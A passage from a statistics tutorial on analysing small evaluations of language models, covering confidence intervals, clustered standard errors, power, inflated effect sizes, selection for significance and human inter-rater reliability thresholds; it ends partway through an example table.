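With the normal approximation, 36 agreements in 40 trials give a standard error of 0.047 and an interval from 81 to 99 percent. For agreement on 7 of 8 questions, the interval runs from 65 to 110 percent, although no rate can exceed 100 percent. If the models agree on every question, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, however few questions there were. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that both problems occur in practice, on a benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools. The CLT is the central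 limit theorem, which the normal approximation relies on. It says that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve.

The Wilson interval avoids these problems by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed one. It includes every true rate that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. If the true rate were 77 percent, for example, the standard error with 40 trials would be 0.067. The observed 90 percent would then be 1.95 standard errors away, so 77 percent is just inside the interval. With z = 1.96, the formula is:

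interval = (p + z² / 2n ± z × √(p × (1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²)) / (1 + z² / n)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. It contains every rate that a two-sided binomial test would not reject. For 36 of 40, this is the 76 to 97 percent range given in the first section.

The fourth method, which is Bayesian, starts with a probability for each possible true rate and updates these probabilities with the data. If all rates are equally likely at the start, the updated probabilities after S agreements and F disagreements follow a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1. The middle 95 percent of this distribution is a credible interval. Anyone who accepts the starting assumption can say that the true rate has a 95 percent probability of being inside this interval. Many people wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

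| Method | 36 of 40 trials | 7 of 8 questions | Coverage with 8 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 81 to 99% | 65 to 110% | 65% |
| Wilson | 77 to 96% | 53 to 98% | 93% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 76 to 97% | 47 to 99.7% | 99% |
| Beta posterior | 77 to 96% | 52 to 97% | 93% |

The last column shows how often each method's interval would contain the true rate if that rate were 87.5 percent and a researcher repeated the study many times, with eight independent questions each time. A 95 percent interval should contain it 95 percent of the time. The normal approximation fails mainly because the models would agree on all eight questions in 34 percent of studies, and its interval would then contain only 100 percent.

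The choice between the other three methods matters much less than the choice of what to count as an independent observation. If all 40 trials are independent, the Wilson interval is 19 percentage points wide. If only the eight questions are independent, it is 45 points wide. Both intervals exclude 50 percent but include the chance baselines calculated earlier, 86 percent for the trials and 87.5 percent for the majority answers.

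### Simulations of small evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods on simulated data. They drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 100 percent, generated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. The normal approximation did badly on small datasets. Even with 100 questions, its 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals were close to their stated coverage at every size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

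The bootstrap, which many researchers use when they distrust a formula, also did badly. It draws new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. When we apply it to the eight questions in the worked example, 34 percent of the new samples leave out question 8 and show perfect agreement. The 95 percent interval runs from 70 to 100 percent. The bootstrap can only reuse the questions in the study, so it can't account for kinds of disagreement that none of the eight questions revealed.

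These simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian method, because the true rates came from the same even distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues also tried cases where models were mostly good or mostly bad at the task, the Bayesian intervals became less accurate, but their coverage generally stayed at least as good as the normal approximation's.

In another set of simulations, the questions came in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Repeated runs of one question form a group in the same way. Each simulated group had its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate that the intervals were supposed to contain. All the methods that treated the observations as independent, including Wilson and Clopper-Pearson, had poor coverage on small datasets, as did the normal approximation with a correction for grouping. Only a Bayesian model that included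 the groups had the right coverage at all dataset sizes.

### Clustered standard errors

The correction that failed in these simulations is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended it for evaluations of language models and calculated it for Anthropic models on three large benchmarks. The clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was almost twice as large on MGSM, where each mathematics question appears in several languages, and only 10 percent larger on the reading test RACE-H.

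To calculate it for an agreement study, take each trial's score (1 or 0) minus the overall agreement rate, and add up these differences within each question. Then square the eight sums, add the squares, divide by the squared number of trials and take the square root. In the worked example, each of the seven unanimous questions has a sum of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and question 8 has a sum of 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. The result is:

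√((7 × 0.5² + 3.5²) / 40²) = √(14 / 1,600) = 0.094

This is twice the ordinary standard error of 0.047. A common correction for small samples multiplies the value under the square root by 8/7, which raises the standard error to 0.10.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable with few clusters because the variation between clusters must also be estimated from the data. In the calculation above, question 8 contributes 12.25 of the total of 14. If one in eight questions of this kind is contentious, 34 percent of studies that draw eight questions at random will include no contentious ones. If the models agree on every trial of the uncontentious questions, researchers in those studies would report perfect agreement with a clustered standard error of zero. Other studies would include two or three contentious questions, which would make the standard error too large.

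*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in 20 language models, cites a minimum from econometrics of about 50 clusters. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should have a 5 percent false positive rate have a rate of 8 to 12 percent. The paper applies this to its own study, where the clusters are models. A study with eight questions as its clusters is even further below the minimum.

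Large benchmarks can also have fewer clusters than their size suggests. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, tested whether stories can distort models' sense of time as they do people's. They generated 6,684 pairs of stories from 115 templates, an average of 58 per template, and warn that pairs from one family of templates are not independent. Even if the ICC within templates were only 0.1, the 6,684 pairs would provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

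### Models with effects for questions and models

A mixed-effects model includes the differences between questions in the analysis from the start. In the version that Stanford AIMS Lab uses for correct and incorrect answers, the log-odds that a model answers a question correctly are:

log-odds = model's ability − question's difficulty + interaction

The interaction term allows a model to be unusually good or bad at a particular question. The same structure works for yes/no answers, with terms for how likely each model is to answer yes and how likely each question is to get a yes. To study agreement among several models, a researcher can use pairs of models as the unit instead of single models. Each term comes from a normal distribution, and the analysis estimates how widely the terms vary.

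Estimating some of these variances requires repeated runs. If a model gives a surprising answer in its only run of a question, only further runs can show whether it gives that answer consistently or gave it by chance. Noise also makes questions look more different than they are. In the worked example, the variance between the eight agreement rates is 0.08. Noise within questions accounts for 0.025 / 5 = 0.005 of this, which leaves an estimated variance between questions of 0.075.

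With only eight questions, that variance estimate could easily be far too high or too low. Some software picks the single value that best fits the data and treats it as known. A fully Bayesian analysis, usually called a hierarchical model in this setting, instead averages over all plausible values, so uncertainty about the variance widens the final interval. This type of model had the right coverage in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions.

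Their model, with their starting assumptions, gives an interval of roughly 65 to 98 percent for the worked example. This interval is narrower than the Wilson interval for eight majority answers, partly because the model uses the one match on question 8, but it still includes the chance baseline of 86 percent. With so little data, the starting assumptions affect the result, so a researcher should report them and try others.

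### More questions or more runs

The two variances also show how to divide a fixed number of queries. For K questions with m runs each, the standard error of the agreement rate is:

standard error = √((between-question variance + within-question variance / m) / K)

More runs reduce only the second variance, whereas more questions reduce the effect of both. With the worked example's variances of 0.075 and 0.025, different designs would give these results:

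| Questions | Runs per question | Queries per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.112 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.097 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 0.066 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.050 |

Asking each model 40 questions once, instead of eight questions five times each, would have halved the standard error with the same 40 queries. Keeping the eight questions and running each 1,000 times would have reduced the standard error by only 3 percent.

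Repeating questions helps more when answers vary more between runs. Miller gives an example in which the models' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions, so the within-question variance (1/6) is twice the between-question variance (1/12). Running each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. More runs can never reduce it by more than two thirds, compared with a quarter in the worked example.

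Repeats also make sense when good questions are expensive. If writing and checking a new question costs as much as c runs, the most efficient number of runs per question is:

m = √(c × within-question variance / between-question variance)

In the worked example, the ratio of the variances is one third. If a question costs as much as 12 runs, two runs per question are best. If an expert has to write each question and it costs as much as 100 runs, about six are best. Repeats are also necessary when the claim is about particular questions, or when the researcher wants to measure the within-question variance. To measure that variance, two or three runs of each question are usually more useful than many runs of a few questions.

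Repeated trials are often more useful when they vary something that should not matter, such as the order of the options. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 compared pairs of answers. Agreement was 62.5 percent with three runs in swapped orders and 60.9 percent with six runs in one order, at the same cost. The gain is small, but swapping also reveals position bias, which identical repeats can't. They also cite an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

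Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In Miller's example, a temperature of zero turns every success rate above 50 percent into 100 percent and every rate below it into 0. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance for a single run is unchanged and repeated runs no longer reduce it.

If the provider makes the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" available, reading them directly is better than repeating runs. If A's probability of yes on question 8 were 60 percent and B's were 20 percent, their expected agreement would be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44 percent. This works only if the models answer without reasoning first.

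### Power and tests against 70 percent

A study's power is the probability that it will produce a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Power depends on the size of the effect, the number of independent observations and the rate the researcher tests against. A study with low power is likely to miss real effects, and the effects it does detect tend to look larger than they are.

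Researchers who claim that two models agree more often than human raters should test against the human rate. If that rate is 70 percent, a result significantly above 50 percent is not enough. With 30 independent questions and a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, the models need to agree on at least 20 questions to be significantly above 50 percent, but at least 26 (87 percent) to be significantly above 70 percent.

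If the models' true agreement rate is 80 percent, the study has a 97 percent chance of reaching the 20 agreements needed to show that they agree more than half the time, but only about a one in four chance of reaching the 26 needed to show that they agree more than 70 percent of the time. The power to show agreement above 70 percent rises to 52 percent if the true rate is 85 percent, and to 82 percent if it is 90 percent. Distinguishing a true rate of 80 percent from 70 percent with 80 percent power would take about 120 independent questions.

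In the worked example, the result of this test depends heavily on the number of independent observations:

| Observations | Agreements | One-sided p-value against 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 trials | 36 | 0.003 |
| 10 effective trials | 9 | 0.15 |
| 8 questions | 7 | 0.26 |

Perfect agreement on all eight questions would not have been significant either, since the p-value would be 0.7⁸ = 0.058. Even with perfect agreement, a study needs at least nine questions to reach significance against 70 percent, and at least 20 against the example's chance baseline of 86 percent. Researchers can calculate this minimum before collecting any data.

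Comparing the average scores of two models can require far more than a few dozen trials. Under Miller's formula, detecting a true difference of three percentage points with 80 percent power takes 969 independent questions if the question-by-question differences between the models have a variance of 1/9.

### A benchmark with 92 pairs

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether language models can judge AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Its benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, a researcher who was confident in the judgment had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale, and the models had to predict which one. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right on 60 percent of pairs, and the worst on 41 percent.

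Here 50 percent is a reasonable baseline. Baig and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, with two versions of the prompt, and averaged the model's probabilities into a single verdict. A model that always chose the proposal shown first would average exactly one half and receive half a point. Averaging also means that the four queries per pair count as one observation.

The interval is still wide with 92 pairs. A score of 60 percent is about 55 correct, which gives a Wilson interval of 50 to 69 percent and a two-sided p-value of about 0.08 against 50 percent. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance and the other models as within two standard deviations of chance. If the pairs are independent, any score from 37 to 55 correct is compatible with guessing at the usual 5 percent level. A model with a true accuracy of 60 percent would score above this range slightly less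 than half the time.

Fable 5 was the best of 19 models, and the highest of many scores is likely to be partly luck. If 19 models guessed independently, at least one would get 55 or more pairs right about half the time. Real models make similar choices, which lowers this probability. Fable 5's score also rose from 48 to 60 percent as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence that the result is more than luck.

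Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the 92 pairs are not fully independent. They use only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs, so a model that misjudges one proposal could get several pairs wrong. Before the researchers limited each proposal to ten pairs, one appeared in 40 of 166. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56 percent on the final benchmark, but noticeably less without the most common proposals. One researcher also supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, so the benchmark partly measures how well models predict that person's taste.

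Baig and colleagues estimate, from 85 pairs, that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77 percent of the time. The Wilson interval for this figure is 67 to 85 percent, which overlaps slightly with Fable 5's. Two rates can still differ significantly when their intervals overlap. If the pairs are treated as independent, the interval for the difference is 4 to 31 percentage points, so the human advantage is fairly clear on these pairs.

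This advantage applies to a selected set of judgments. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers confirmed that human agreement was better than chance only when the raters had discussed the proposals in pairs and reported strong confidence. The researcher accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

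Seven of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested scored between 41 and 49 percent. A score near 50 percent is weak evidence that a model has no skill at the task, because a model with a true accuracy of 60 percent could get such a score on 92 pairs. None of the seven did significantly worse than guessing, which would take a score of 36 of 92 (39 percent) or lower. To detect a true accuracy of 60 percent with 80 percent power, the benchmark would need about 194 independent pairs, roughly twice as many as it has.

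## Large effect sizes from small studies

A paper on the worked example would report a large effect, h = 0.93, next to its tiny p-value. Effect sizes can mislead just as p-values can, and in small studies of language models they are usually too large. This can happen because the baseline is too low, the answers vary too little, or the researcher published only the result that reached significance.

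### Cohen's h and Cohen's d

Cohen's h compares two proportions. In an agreement study, p₁ is the observed agreement rate and p₀ is the rate to compare it with:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₀)

A given difference is easier to detect near 0 or 100 percent than in the middle, and the transformation accounts for this. With 46 observations in each of two groups, a study has a 48 percent chance of detecting a difference between 45 and 65 percent, but an 82 percent chance of detecting one between 5 and 25 percent. Two differences with the same h are about equally easy to detect, but they may not be equally important.

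Cohen's d compares two averages by dividing the difference between them by the standard deviation within the groups:

d = (mean₁ − mean₀) / standard deviation

IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so a difference of 7.5 points between two groups is a d of 0.5.

For both measures, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Cohen (1992) explains in *A Power Primer* that he meant a medium effect to be "visible to the naked eye of a careful observer". A small effect would be noticeably smaller than that but not trivial, and a large effect would be as far above medium as a small one was below it. Cohen says he set these values subjectively. He intended them to help researchers plan a study when they had no idea how large an effect to expect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two averages, a study needs 393 people per group for a small effect, 64 for a medium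 one and 26 for a large one.

Cohen advised researchers to avoid his labels "small", "medium" and "large" whenever theory or experience in their own field could supply better values. Correll, Mellinger and colleagues (2020), in *Avoid Cohen's 'Small', 'Medium', and 'Large' for Power Analysis*, reject the labels even for planning studies. Cohen illustrated them with differences between groups of people, such as the difference in average height between 15- and 16-year-old girls (about 0.2 standard deviations) and between 13- and 18-year-old girls (about 0.8). There is no reason to expect the same thresholds to separate small from large differences between runs of a language model.

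### The baseline's error carries over

Because h is a subtraction, any error in the baseline goes straight into the result. *A Power Primer* defines h for two observed proportions, but researchers also use it to compare one observed proportion with a fixed value, as *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) does with the proportion under the null hypothesis. The effect size then depends on which null hypothesis the researcher chose. For the 90 percent agreement in the worked example, different baselines give these values:

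| Baseline | Difference in percentage points | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 0.93 |
| 70% | 20 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 10 | 0.28 |
| 86% | 4 | 0.12 |

The effect is below the threshold for small when measured against the chance baseline of 86 percent. That baseline itself has an h of 0.80 when compared with 50 percent, just enough to count as large. A paper could therefore report a large effect for two models whose answers are independent.

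An h also needs a confidence interval. Against a fixed baseline, its standard error is about 1 / √n, where n is the number of independent observations. If all 40 trials were independent, the interval around 0.93 would run from 0.62 to 1.24. For the eight majority answers, h against 50 percent is 0.85, with an interval from about 0.15 to 1.54. The data are therefore compatible with effects ranging from less than small to almost twice the size of a large one. Calculating this interval does not test whether 50 percent was the right baseline.

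### Answers that hardly vary

Suppose a model rates an essay 7.0 out of 10 on average with one prompt and 7.2 with another. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points, as they might if they came from many different people, d is 0.1. If they come from repeated runs of one model and have a standard deviation of 0.05 points, d is 4. The difference between the prompts is 0.2 points in both cases.

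Cohen's d measures an effect against the standard deviation, which in human ratings reflects how much people differ. In repeated runs of one model, the standard deviation reflects only the model's randomness, which may be close to zero. A d of 4 therefore means that the difference is large compared with that randomness.

In the worked example, d can rise sharply when the standard deviation shrinks. The eight questions have an average agreement rate of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.28, so a version of d that measures the distance from 50 percent is 0.4 / 0.28 = 1.4. If the models had matched in four of the five runs of question 8 instead of one, overall agreement would have risen from 90 to 97.5 percent and h from 0.93 to 1.25. But the standard deviation would have fallen to 0.07, and d would have risen to 6.7. With perfect agreement on all eight questions, the standard deviation would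 be zero and d would be undefined, whereas h cannot exceed 1.57 against a baseline of 50 percent.

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) gave four models the materials from 14 behavioral experiments that Many Labs 2, a large replication project, had already repeated with people. They collected 1,000 responses for each setup, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. At the two lowest temperatures, 0.1 and 0.5, they found 12 effect sizes above 4.0, the largest of which was 21.6. No effect size in the Many Labs project exceeded 2.0, even in the original studies.

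In one of the experiments, the text called people either "consumers" or "individuals", and participants said how much they trusted others to save water. GPT-4o's effect size was 6.53 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.59 at 0.5. Raising the temperature spread the answers out but caused no other visible shift in the distributions the researchers examined, so most of the drop probably came from the larger standard deviation.

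Effect sizes can remain very large even at a normal temperature. The effect of 21.6 came from an experiment on whether people think a company executive caused a side effect intentionally, which they do more often when the side effect is harmful. GPT-4o's effect size was 15.1 at a temperature of 0.1, 21.6 at 0.5 and still 10.4 at 1.0. Higher temperatures can also make answers unusable. At 1.5, two of the models gave usable answers for only five of the 14 experiments.

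A huge d is not good evidence that a difference exists. In an experiment on child custody decisions, GPT-4o had an effect size of −15.7, but a separate test gave a p-value of 0.79. In three cases, an effect was significant in one direction at one temperature and in the opposite direction at another. When a model gave the same answer every time, Saynova and colleagues could not calculate an effect size and counted the result as a failed replication. A few stray answers can therefore determine whether a very consistent model has an enormous effect size or one that cannot be calculated.

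Prompt wording can also change the standard deviation. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compared answers to 1,310 questionnaire items under different prompts. When the prompt told models to simulate a human, the typical variance was about 61 percent lower than with a neutral prompt. The same difference in means would then give a d about 60 percent larger.

Low variance affects other statistics differently. Bhattacharyya and colleagues first tried an analysis of variance with each run as a participant. Nearly identical runs inflate F-scores, and theirs were much higher than those in the human study they were following. All the interactions they tested were statistically significant. But eta squared, the share of the total variation that a factor explains, was consistently very small, and they concluded that the results had little practical significance.

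More runs do not correct an inflated d. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether language models can control their own internal activity, gives a standard formula for its standard error:

standard error of d = √((n₁ + n₀) / (n₁ × n₀) + d² / (2 × (n₁ + n₀)))

With 1,000 runs in each of two conditions, a d of 21.6 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 20.9 to 22.3. The interval is narrow because the researcher has measured the model's consistency precisely. Researchers can instead report the difference in its original units, as Zheng and colleagues do in their study of interacting copies. They also leave the standardized effect undefined when the standard deviation is below 0.05.

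Inflated effect sizes can also lead researchers to make the next study too small. Lin describes a case in which a standard sample-size formula, applied to statistics from a language model, called for only a fraction of the observations needed in a human study. For 80 percent power, a study needs roughly 16 / d² observations per group, which is less than one when d is 4.8.

### A reported effect of 4.8

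The forum post *Cross-Model Semantic Convergence Across Independent LLM Architectures* reports a headline effect size of d = 4.8. It also reports more than 95 percent similarity among the answers of 16 or 17 model instances, from about eight to ten architectures made by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. All the instances received prompts in the same standardized format. If the scores in two groups followed bell curves, a d of 4.8 would mean that a random score from the lower group exceeded a random score from the higher group only about once in 3,000 comparisons.

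The post gives neither the two averages nor the standard deviation behind this figure, so readers can't tell how much of it comes from a large difference and how much from a small spread. A gap of 12 percentage points in similarity would give a d of 4.8 if the standard deviation were 2.5 points, but only 1.2 if it were 10 points.

The paper offers three possible explanations for the convergence. The prompts may leave the models little freedom in how to answer, the models may have similar internal representations of meaning, or the convergence may be an artifact of the prompt format that better controls would remove. Only similar internal representations would be a discovery about the models. The effect size cannot show which explanation is correct, because a restrictive prompt would also make the answers more similar and reduce their spread, and both changes increase d.

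The author acknowledges this uncertainty, does not claim that the models are aware or coordinate with each other, and mainly asks for criticism of the design, better controls, other measures of similarity and independent replication. The author links to full transcripts and analysis scripts and plans a small replication package with a single prompt, which other researchers could use to check whether that prompt produces similar answers again. To find out whether the prompt itself causes the similarity, they would also need prompts with the same format but different content, and others with the same content but a looser format.

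### Selection for significance

Even with the right baseline and a sensible standard deviation, published effects from small studies tend to be too large. Chance makes some estimates too high and others too low. If researchers publish only the significant ones, most published estimates will be ones that are too high.

Suppose a study has 20 independent questions and a correct baseline of 50 percent. For a significant result in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, the models must agree on at least 15 questions, or 75 percent. If their true agreement rate is 60 percent, the study has only a 13 percent chance of a significant result, and the observed rate in significant results averages 78 percent. The average excess over chance in those results is therefore 28 percentage points, 2.8 times the true excess of 10. Even the minimum of 15 agreements gives an excess of 25 points. The true effect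 is small (h = 0.20), but every significant result shows an effect that is at least medium (h = 0.52 or more).

The same calculation for other true rates gives:

| True agreement rate | Chance of a significant result | Average observed rate when significant | Exaggeration of the excess over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 6% | 77% | 5.4 times |
| 60% | 13% | 78% | 2.8 times |
| 70% | 42% | 80% | 1.5 times |
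| 80% | 80% | 83% | 1.1 times |

Statistically significant results from studies of this size show an agreement rate of roughly 80 percent whether the true rate is 55 or 80 percent, so the published figure is a poor guide to the true rate. Larger studies exaggerate less. With 100 questions and a true rate of 60 percent, the power is 62 percent and the average significant result is 63 percent, which overstates the excess over 50 percent by a factor of 1.3.

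*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, as the average factor by which statistically significant results overestimate the size of an effect. The Type S (sign) error is the chance that a significant result points in the wrong direction. For normally distributed estimates, the exaggeration ratio is 1.12 at 80 percent power and becomes a problem when power is below about 50 percent. Sign errors become a problem when power is below about 10 percent.

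In a survey of 2,972 people, 56 percent of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48 percent for other parents (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference would be well under one percentage point, which is too small for a survey of this size to estimate reliably. Even if the true difference were a full point, a statistically significant result from this survey would overestimate it by a factor of eight on average and would have a 19 percent chance of being in the wrong direction.

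The calculation needs an estimate of the true effect from outside the study, since the study's own estimate may be exaggerated. Small agreement studies rarely have a good outside estimate, because earlier results often come from other models and questions, and many come from studies that are also small. Gelman and Carlin advise trying a range of plausible values, as in the table above.

The method has drawn some criticism, including from one of its inventors. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, recommends it to others but would not typically use it directly, because it still summarizes results by whether they are significant. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, since the original paper recommends doing the calculations both before and after collecting data. This disagreement does not affect the arithmetic. If researchers published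 every result with its confidence interval, the published record as a whole would no longer have this exaggeration, though a reader who noticed only the striking results would still see inflated effects.

### Choices of prompt, model, coding and stopping point

A researcher can also select favorable results within a single study. In the worked example, pairing the runs by number gives 36 matches and an h of 0.93 against 50 percent. The most favorable pairing gives 38 matches and an h of 1.12. If the researcher stops after question 7, or drops question 8 as ambiguous, agreement is perfect and h is 1.57, the maximum. Each choice would be easy to defend, and readers of the paper might never learn that the researcher had alternatives.

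Researchers studying language models have many ways to search for a larger effect because new data take little time or money to collect. If one prompt produces disappointing agreement, the researcher can try another within minutes, replace one of the models, count "possibly" as a yes, or keep adding questions until the p-value falls below 0.05. Suppose five prompts are each tested on a separate set of 20 independent questions, and the true agreement rate is 60 percent for all of them. The best of the five results will show 72.5 percent agreement on average, although none of the prompts is better than the others. If the prompts shared the same questions, their results would be related, so picking the best would inflate agreement less, but it would still inflate it.

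Gelman (2017) cites this kind of flexibility to explain how researchers so regularly find significant results for effects that are close to zero. It doesn't require dishonesty, since a researcher may sincerely decide, after seeing the answers, that question 8 was badly worded.

Preregistration limits these choices. Before collecting the data, the researcher publishes a dated plan that fixes the prompts, the model versions, the temperature, the coding rule, the main analysis and when data collection will stop. Lin recommends naming one or a few main comparisons and correcting for their number, for example with the Holm procedure. With three comparisons and a 5 percent threshold, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 3, the next below 0.05 / 2 and the last below 0.05, and the researcher stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. All other analyses count as exploratory. The paper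 should also disclose prompts the researcher tried and abandoned.

Prompts usually need some trial and error, which is hard to fit into a fixed plan. Lin's solution is to first register a plan for developing and testing the questions, then register the final version before the main experiment. Researchers may still depart from the plan if they explain why and report the original analysis too.

Preregistration offers less protection in this field because a researcher could run the whole study privately in an afternoon, see which prompt works best and then register that prompt. Testing a model released after the registration date would help, because nobody outside the developer could have tried the prompts on it before registration. Preregistration also doesn't address the other sources of inflated effect sizes. If the plan specifies a baseline of 50 percent or a standard deviation from nearly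 identical runs, the effect size will be just as misleading.

### Effects that really are large

Defenders of large effect sizes can reply that some effects in language models are much larger than any in psychology. A person's answer depends on mood, memory and many other influences that an experimenter can't control, while one added sentence in a prompt can reverse a model's answer in every run. A limit of 2.0 on effect sizes in human experiments is therefore no reason to dismiss a larger effect in a model.

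Some effects are clearly large even without a standardized measure. In the study by Berg and colleagues, six of the seven models reported experience at least 64 percentage points more often after instructions to focus on their own focusing than in the control conditions. The instructions strongly affected the answers, but the size of the effect does not show why.

The original units are the best place to start for other studies too. A difference of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale is small even if it appears in every run. In the worked example, the 40-point gap between 90 and 50 percent would be large if 50 percent were the right baseline, but the four-point gap between 90 and 86 percent is small. Lin advises researchers to pay more attention to whether a pattern persists across prompts, settings and models than to the size of any one effect.

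New questions would provide a much stronger test than more runs. Suppose A and B answered 40 different questions once each and agreed on 36, and the correct baseline was 50 percent because A had said yes to half of the questions. The agreement rate and the h of 0.93 would be the same as in the original example, but the 95 percent interval for h, from 0.62 to 1.24, would now be based on 40 independent questions. Even its lower end would be above a medium effect. If the questions were a fair sample, the researcher could reasonably describe agreement between A and B as far above chance on questions of that kind.

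Whether the effect extends beyond the tested models is a separate question. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, repeated an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines with or without an AI-generated credibility label. They gave three models, all at temperature zero, the same headlines and a short description of each participant, then analyzed the human and model ratings in the same way. They measured the effect with partial eta squared, which is the variation explained by the labels divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

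| Source of ratings | Partial eta squared for the labels |
|---|---|
| People | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.002 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.168 |

For two groups of equal size, Llama's effect size of 0.168 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.9, and GPT-5.2's 0.003 to a d of about 0.1. A researcher who tested only Llama would have reported that credibility labels have a large effect, which may be true of that model. The same experiment with GPT-5.2 would have given an effect below the usual threshold for a small one.

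## Comparing models with human inter-rater reliability

The imaginary paper on models A and B concludes that their 90 percent agreement exceeds the 70 percent typical of human raters. The study had no human raters. The 70 percent figure is a rule of thumb for the minimum acceptable agreement between people who score the same work with the same instructions, not an estimate of how often people agree.

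### Where the 70 percent comes from

A common source for the 70 percent agreement guideline is Stemler (2004), *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, a guide for researchers who have several people rate essays, lessons or similar material. Stemler mentions the guideline as typical in the literature but gives no derivation. It appears to be a convention, and nothing in statistics favors 70 over 65 or 75.

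The rule helps researchers decide whether their raters are interchangeable. If two teachers score a sample of essays with the same guide and nearly always agree, the school can divide the remaining essays between them and have each essay read only once. If they agree less than 70 percent of the time, the school should train them further or rewrite the guide. Good raters may agree far more often than that on an easy task but never reach 70 percent on a hard one. The imaginary paper treats this minimum as an average.

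The number 0.70 is also used as a minimum for statistics other than the share of matching answers, which adds to the confusion. Stemler distinguishes consensus, where raters give the same scores, from consistency, where they rank the work in the same way. If one teacher always scores one point higher than another, their scores never match but have a correlation of 1. A correlation of 0.70 is a common minimum for consistency, and Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory* (1978) suggests 0.70 for the reliability of a test in early research.

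### Thresholds for kappa and alpha

The best-known conventions for interpreting kappa are the labels that Landis and Koch proposed in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), though they called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". In *Interrater reliability* (2012), McHugh considers such labels too lenient for health research because they could make a dangerous amount of error in patient data sound acceptable. McHugh proposes stricter labels and notes that many textbooks set the minimum for percent agreement at 80, not 70.

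| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | slight | none |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair | minimal |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate | weak |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial | moderate |
| 0.81 to 1 | almost perfect | strong, or almost perfect above 0.90 |

The Landis and Koch scale for kappa and the McHugh scale differ mainly in their labels, though some boundaries also differ by 0.01. Landis and Koch call a kappa of 0.50 "moderate", while McHugh calls it "weak".

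Krippendorff's alpha, the usual coefficient in content analysis, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In the worked example, A and B disagree in 4 of 40 paired trials, so the observed disagreement is 0.10. The expected disagreement is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the pooled 80 (74 yes and 6 no) differ, which is 2 × 74 × 6 / (80 × 79) = 0.14. Alpha is therefore 0.29, about the same as kappa. For the eight majority answers, observed and expected disagreement are both 0.125, so alpha is 0. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing answers, and it can treat a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller disagreement.

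Krippendorff advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions if alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. These limits are conventions that go back to a policy he and his colleagues adopted for a study of television in 1969. He recommends stricter limits where a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences.

None of these thresholds applies to percent agreement. Suppose two people mark whether each of 100 chatbot answers follows the user's instructions.

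| | Rater 2: yes | Rater 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: yes | 88 | 5 | 93 |
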